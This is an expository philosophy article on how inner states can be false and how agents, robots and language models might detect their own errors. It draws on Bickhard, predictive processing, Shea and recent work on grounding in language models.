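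A more basic worry is that the brain compares its predictions only with sensory input, never with tigers or flies, so it seems able to discover only that the input was not what it predicted. Pain and Mann agree that a model has no direct access to the world. They cite the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's argument that reducing prediction error in the long run also increases the information a model carries about the world. This shows why attending to input is useful, but a state can carry information without being accurate, as with the person wearing prism glasses.

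Gładziejewski can answer that the hypothesis is about the tiger even though the evidence is sensory, just as a detective's theory can be about a murder although she has seen only fingerprints. This reply works if something other than prediction error makes the hypothesis about tigers. For Gładziejewski, the hypothesis is about tigers partly because of its place in a model that resembles the causal structure of the world. To count as an error, a hypothesis must also lead to actions that don't reduce prediction error effectively on average and in the long run, which allows for an occasional lucky mistake. But if a false hypothesis always led to the same inputs as the true one, whatever the agent did, it would not count as an error on this definition, and the agent could not detect it by checking.

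Bickhard's pond creature is in a similar position, because it checks an inner state rather than the grub. The two theories differ more in what an expectation is. For Bickhard, an expectation about biting doesn't itself make the creature bite. In predictive processing, an agent can act by predicting the result it wants and then making the prediction come true. On seeing a tiger, it might adopt the hypothesis that it is somewhere safe, and run until that is true. Gładziejewski compares this to marking a destination on a map rather than one's present position.

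This makes it harder to trace a failure to a false state. While the agent runs from the tiger, its prediction of safety doesn't match its input, but that error shows how far it is from safety, not that it was wrong about the tiger. The brain must somehow treat this error differently from one that should change its view of the world. Bickhard's theory avoids the difficulty because it separates what the agent wants from what it expects an action to do. If the pond creature wants food and hasn't yet bitten anything, no expectation has failed.

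### Alice and the cancelled bus

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, published in 2024, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in the other direction. They don't ask how an agent detects a false state, but whether its failures show that it must have had one. Alice, a student, wants to get to her university. She goes to a bus stop that is only a pole with no timetable, because she remembers that a direct bus usually comes at 9:05. The company cancelled the service the day before, and no bus comes. Waiting there was a poor way to reach the university, but Alice doesn't seem irrational. Bielecka and Miłkowski put the argument as follows:

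1. The agent is instrumentally rational, meaning that it can choose suitable means to its goals.
2. If it is instrumentally rational and represents its situation adequately, it selects means that are likely to achieve its goals.
3. Sometimes it selects means that are not likely to achieve them.
4. So either it is not instrumentally rational or it does not represent its situation adequately.
5. So it does not represent its situation adequately.

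The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than they need, because an agent that represents nothing also fails to represent its situation adequately. To conclude that Alice misrepresented her situation, we have to add that she represented it in some way. That is easy to grant for Alice, who could tell us when she expected the bus, but harder for their other example, a dog that looks for a bone its owner has already dug up. They describe the dog as unaware that the bone is gone, but a dog can be unaware of this without having a false state about it. An enactivist could say the dog returned to the spot out of habit. Better evidence would be a dog that took a new route to the same spot, or that dug there only when it had seen someone bury a bone.

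The second premise also needs qualification. A patient may understand her illness perfectly and choose a treatment that will probably fail, because every other treatment is worse. Bielecka and Miłkowski partly allow for this, noting that people could understand climate change completely and still have little power to stop it. A chess player may see the whole board correctly and overlook a winning move. Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that rational agents can calculate only so much, so they can't call the player irrational. They could say that he misrepresented the consequences of his move. But if every bad choice by a rational agent counts as a misrepresentation of something, the premise is true by definition and no longer helps us find out whether the agent had a false state.

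"Likely" is ambiguous too. Waiting was likely to work given what Alice remembered, but not given the cancellation. The third premise is true of her only in the second sense, so the argument requires judging the agent's choices against the facts, including facts it had no way of knowing. This is reasonable for explaining why Alice failed to reach the university, but it leaves open whether she could discover her mistake.

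A critic who treats beliefs as useful fictions might accept this and say that we merely interpret Alice as having a false belief. Bielecka and Miłkowski answer with a second argument, about processes inside the agent. In some experiments, people learn to hold back a movement in response to a signal they don't consciously see. If someone succeeds or fails at this without knowing why, the explanation must lie in brain mechanisms, not in the person's thoughts. If these mechanisms are working properly and still select the wrong action, they must not have represented the situation adequately. This is a better answer to the critic, because solitary animals and unconscious mechanisms can learn without anyone interpreting them. But the argument has the same form as the first, so it also leaves open the possibility that the mechanisms failed because they represented nothing.

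Bielecka and Miłkowski claim that learning from mistakes requires at least a rudimentary representation. Yet they also say that a machine-learning system can calculate the difference between expected and actual values, and the Watt governor can respond to discrepancies, without representing anything. On their view, real error detection requires sensitivity to whether a state is accurate, for instance by checking it against several sources. The claim that an agent has false states therefore depends on this check, and the argument from rational failure adds little for agents in which we haven't yet found one.

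Shea connects failure with misrepresentation without assuming that the agent is rational. In a reply to critics, he gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they misrepresent the world so radically. He contrasts this with the effects of brain lesions, which are explained by the physical properties of the inner states, not their content. The same distinction separates the three possible causes of the frog's failure. If there was no fly, the frog failed because its state was false, whereas a jammed sensor would make the failure a result of damage.

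None of these accounts of error detection provides a truth condition on its own. They take it from biological functions, from a model's resemblance to the world, or from the role of a state in explaining success. They explain more fully than Bickhard how an agent can register an error, because a check against an independent source can make it more probable that the failure came from a particular false state rather than from the action or the sensor. They don't require the agent to understand error. Shea's signals come closest to such an understanding, since they are about another of the agent's states, but a monkey can have them without ever thinking that it was wrong about the juice.

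## Whether a machine's states can be false for the machine, 1993 to 2026

A programmer can decide that a certain pattern of bits stands for a temperature. Bickhard pointed out in 1993 that only the programmer knows about this decision. Nothing in the computer records that the pattern stands for anything. People usually assume that a frog represents something and ask what it represents, but he thinks that if a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer, little else in it could mean anything to it.

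In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard argues that engineers who build robots will end up giving them representations of their own, whether or not the engineers call them that.

### Sorting inputs and expecting outcomes

An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Bickhard had in mind networks that learn to sort their inputs, for instance into pictures with and without a face. He compares such a network to a transducer, a device that engineers build to respond to one kind of input. Only the network learns its task, but he thinks that "neither one takes anything to be on the other end of its inputs". In his terms, sorting puts a machine in contact with the world but doesn't give it content.

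A robot differs because its outputs change its surroundings, which then change its inputs. For example, a robot arm might have a camera, a gripper, and an internal state, HELD, that comes on when the gripper meets resistance. When the robot's network classifies an image as graspable, it sets up a pointer to gripping that is linked to HELD, indicating that gripping would turn HELD on. If the network classifies a poster of a cup as graspable, the robot closes its gripper on air and HELD stays off. The indication was false and, as Bickhard puts it, "falsified for the robot". The network still matters because it determines what the robot expects and when.

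In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) requires less than Bickhard. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. On this view, if a cold draught makes the sensor read 60 when the room is already at 70, the thermostat has a false state. But it compares its reading only with its setting, so it turns on the heating without detecting the error. A thermostat would come closer to meeting Bickhard's requirements if it also predicted that its reading would rise within ten minutes, and switched to a second sensor when the reading didn't rise.

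Bickhard's later emphasis on self-maintenance seems to count against the view that robots can represent. If functions depend on helping a process to continue, a factory robot arm is a doubtful case, because it relies entirely on electricity that people supply. A robot that finds its own charger is a stronger candidate, since its movements help to keep its computing going. But Bickhard introduces the flame as an example of self-maintenance in the same paper in which he says that representation can emerge in machines, so he evidently thought the two ideas were compatible. He leaves it unclear whether a machine must maintain itself in order to represent.

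Under Vehkavaara's amendment, a representation needs some goal, but the goal need not be survival, so the factory arm would count as having representations. The amendment also fits the robot paper better, since in that paper an indication is false whenever none of the expected states occurs. The appeal to self-maintenance therefore doesn't undermine the claim that a robot can register a failed expectation, but it casts doubt on whether the failure is bad for the robot, because a robot that never grips anything may last just as long as one that does.

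According to Singularity Weblog's *Can Computers And Robots Actually Think?*, Bickhard denied that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, could think, partly because it doesn't interact. Interaction no longer separates robots from language models, many of which now run programs, search files and respond to the results. It is still unsettled whether these models have expectations that the results can falsify.

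### Whether training counts as selection

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's connection strengths, or weights, to make the token that comes next in the training text more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, for example to give answers that people prefer.

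This process isn't natural selection, because nothing reproduces during it. But Dretske and Papineau already allowed learning to create functions, and Shea counts learning from feedback as one source of them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take Shea's theory to explain how systems without an evolutionary past can acquire content. This seems right. If food rewards can give a function to a state in a young bird's brain, it is hard to see why corrections couldn't do the same in a network, unless only living things can have functions.

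*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world, provided that each state carries information about the thing it represents and training selected it for carrying that information. The information can come indirectly. Most people know of enriched uranium only through words, yet their thoughts are about uranium, and a model's training text likewise comes from people who deal with the world. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that direct reference to things in the world is what matters, but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

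The second condition is harder to meet, because training might select only for predicting text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that then completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital.

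Williams uses the model's training to determine its task. Pre-training rewards a false sentence as much as a true one if people write it as often. In the later stage, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards. Williams argues that this stage selects against false answers because they are false, since the raters look for honesty as well as helpfulness. "Warsaw" could then be a correct output for a model that has only been pre-trained but incorrect for one that has also learned from raters.

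But raters make mistakes. Suppose they judge 100 pairs of answers, one true and one false, and choose the true answer in 90 pairs and a popular misconception in the other 10. Training has then rewarded true answers 90 times and approved answers 100 times. This is worse than the problem of the fly and the pellet, because pellets never fed a frog, whereas the misconceptions were fully rewarded. A theory that bases content on what was rewarded seems to imply that the model's states are about what raters will approve.

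Williams could reply that the raters usually approved of an answer because it was true, just as Neander holds that the frog's eye responds to an object by responding to light. The reply is good only where raters know the subject. A reward based on running a program and checking its output would avoid this difficulty if the check was sound.

The raters also have thoughts, and a theory of original content was supposed to explain content without appealing to anyone's thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how a state got its meaning is a separate question from whether it now has meaning without an interpreter. A pupil's beliefs are her own even though she learned them from a teacher. This is a fair answer for machines, but their theory then takes human content for granted and doesn't explain how content could first arise.

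### Board positions and capital cities

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without being shown the board or the rules. Its internal activity encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed the activity for a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions shifted to moves that fitted the altered board.

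If the altered state represented the board, it was false of the game. It changed the network's predictions, which were all the researchers measured. To test whether the network could detect that its board was wrong, they would have had to continue the game with moves that were impossible on the altered board and check whether the network restored the original state.

It is harder to show that a model of ordinary language represents the world, because facts about words often match facts about things. Williams describes a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues of how models name capital cities. Adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activity of a layer of the network changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the output would have been "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the vector is only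 part of the mechanism. The result suggests that the model uses a relation between its states, but that relation could correspond either to the one between countries and their capitals or to the one between words that people often use together.

Williams proposes testing cases where the facts differ from common word pairings. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. An experimenter could adjust the model's states to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. For a model with only pre-training, better performance would mean predicting more probable text rather than giving more true answers.

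Chen and colleagues came close to this in a 2023 experiment. They pushed two models' activity for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at identifying which country a city was in. Williams objects that the experimenters didn't test any rival correspondence. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although neither model had learned from human feedback.

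Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either. Some researchers have found that large networks organise their inputs in similar ways, and suggested that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity can't show why a state means one thing rather than another that occurs alongside it, which is the disjunction problem again. They add that larger networks offer more chances for accidental correlations, and that much of the reported similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026.

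The right content may also be something people have no word for. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world the way people do. A model's answer could then be false by human standards even though the state behind it was true, much as the frog's state is true of a pellet if it means "small dark moving thing".

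### Three kinds of feedback

Even if a model's state is false, the model may have no way to detect the error. Language models receive several kinds of feedback, which differ in what they could reveal about such errors.

| Feedback | What is expected | What is compared | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Each possible next token, with some probability | These probabilities and the actual token | The weights |
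| A failed test or tool call | Success, if the model set up that expectation | The expected result and the message that arrives | What the model does next in that session |
| An internal signal | Possibly nothing about the next input | Two of the model's own states | The answer, if the model uses the signal |

The training loss measures how improbable the token that came next was according to the model. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 and "Kraków" 0.2, the loss is −ln(0.7), about 0.36, when the text continues with "Warsaw", and −ln(0.2), about 1.61, when it continues with "Kraków". Either way, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. The loss on one token doesn't show that the prediction was false, since "Warsaw" may in fact come next seven times in ten. As with the monkey that expects juice on most trials, only the pattern over many cases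 is good evidence of error.

Buckner's theory comes closest to counting a prediction error in training as falsification for the system, because training on the error makes the model's states better at tracking something. But the weights usually stay fixed once people are using the model, and Buckner accepts that an agent that can't improve has no forward-looking content. He might reply that a model can still learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation, without any change to its weights. Bickhard would find an expectation in training but no interaction, because the model's predictions don't change the training text. There is also the question of whether the system includes the training program, which compares the predictions with the text.

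A failed test is more like the robot's empty gripper. Suppose a model changes some code, runs a test, and gets a message that the test failed. The message depends on what the model did, and it can lead the model to revise the code. Under Bickhard's theory, this would be falsification for the model only if one of its states had already indicated that the change would succeed. Otherwise, the model may just be classifying the word "failed" as another input and revising the code because it learned from many texts in which programmers do so after such messages.

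Researchers could test whether a model's response to a failure depends on its failed expectation as well as on the failure message. They would first need to find an inner state that predicted success. They could then weaken that state in some runs before the result arrived, while keeping the code and the message the same. If the model searched less thoroughly for a fault in those runs, its response would depend partly on the expectation. If the search didn't change, the message alone would probably explain the response.

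The failure still wouldn't show which of the model's states was false. The model may have misunderstood the program, or understood it and made a typing error, or the test may be faulty. Opening the file or running a second test could help, as the buzz helped the frog. It is also unclear whose error it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such systems belongs to the language model, to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools, or to a loop that extends over time. If one program stores the expectation and another checks it, the arrangement may register an error that the language model doesn't.

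An internal signal could arise before any result comes back. For example, a model might be about to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, while other activity in the network favours "Canberra". Researchers may be able to detect this conflict with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some property from a network's activity. If only the probe responds to the conflict, then only an observer has detected it. If the conflict makes the model check or change its answer, and this response is sensitive to accuracy, Bielecka and Miłkowski could call it error detection. Bickhard would also want one of the conflicting states to be an expectation about an action's result. Like any coherence check, this one would miss an error that both states had inherited from the same mistaken texts.

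In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) discusses a kind of representation that requires both a truth condition and a system that registers error. A false state must be a failure "recognized within the system's own organization", and the system must use the state in a way that depends on what it is about. Wu contrasts this with statistical encoding, which only compresses patterns in data, and thinks it unclear whether language models have gone beyond such encoding. Wu also argues that the main theories, in explaining how representation began, assume a system already organised to represent. Dretske's learning period, for instance, presupposes a creature that can use an indicator.

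The fish that learns to use signals X and Y seems to be a counterexample, since its signals start out meaningless and gain a use through success. Wu could reply that the fish can't combine its signals or draw inferences from them. But then the difficulty concerns more sophisticated states and doesn't show that functions fail to explain simpler ones. "Recognized" is also ambiguous. A model that revises its code because an expectation failed has registered an error, but it could do this without any thought about being wrong.

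### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model's output can be true or false. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If a language model produced the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about. They extend the argument to words without this ambiguity, since any string of sounds or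 marks could have belonged to a different language and meant something else.

Some philosophers reply that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from other people. Someone who has never had any contact with Aristotle can refer to him by using the name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this happens. If Sita merely repeats a remark about a bat that she overheard, her report means whatever the first speaker intended. But a model has learned the word "bat" from people who meant animals and from people who meant sports equipment, so borrowing doesn't by itself determine whose meaning the model has borrowed.

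Something inside the model might determine whether "bat" refers to the animal or the cricket bat. If one state led the model to write next about wings and caves, and another led it to write about cricket, then the state that was active when it produced "bat" would be a reason to favour one reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this state is an intention. But their second premise relies partly on the claim that models trained on text have no information about the things words refer to, and Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute that claim.

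The argument also concerns linguistic outputs, and the frog's state isn't one. A frog's state can be false even though the frog asserts nothing when it snaps, so the owner of a false state need not have ever meant anything by a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what a model writes. This isn't evidence against their argument, because people can also gain knowledge from tree rings, which aren't language.

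According to the function-based theories, some of a trained model's states can have truth conditions that need no interpreter once training is over, although human judgements may have helped to determine them. Bickhard's theory explains how a machine could register its own error if it has expected outcomes and acts differently when they don't occur. Neither approach shows that a machine understands error, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming language models have any conception of truth or falsity.
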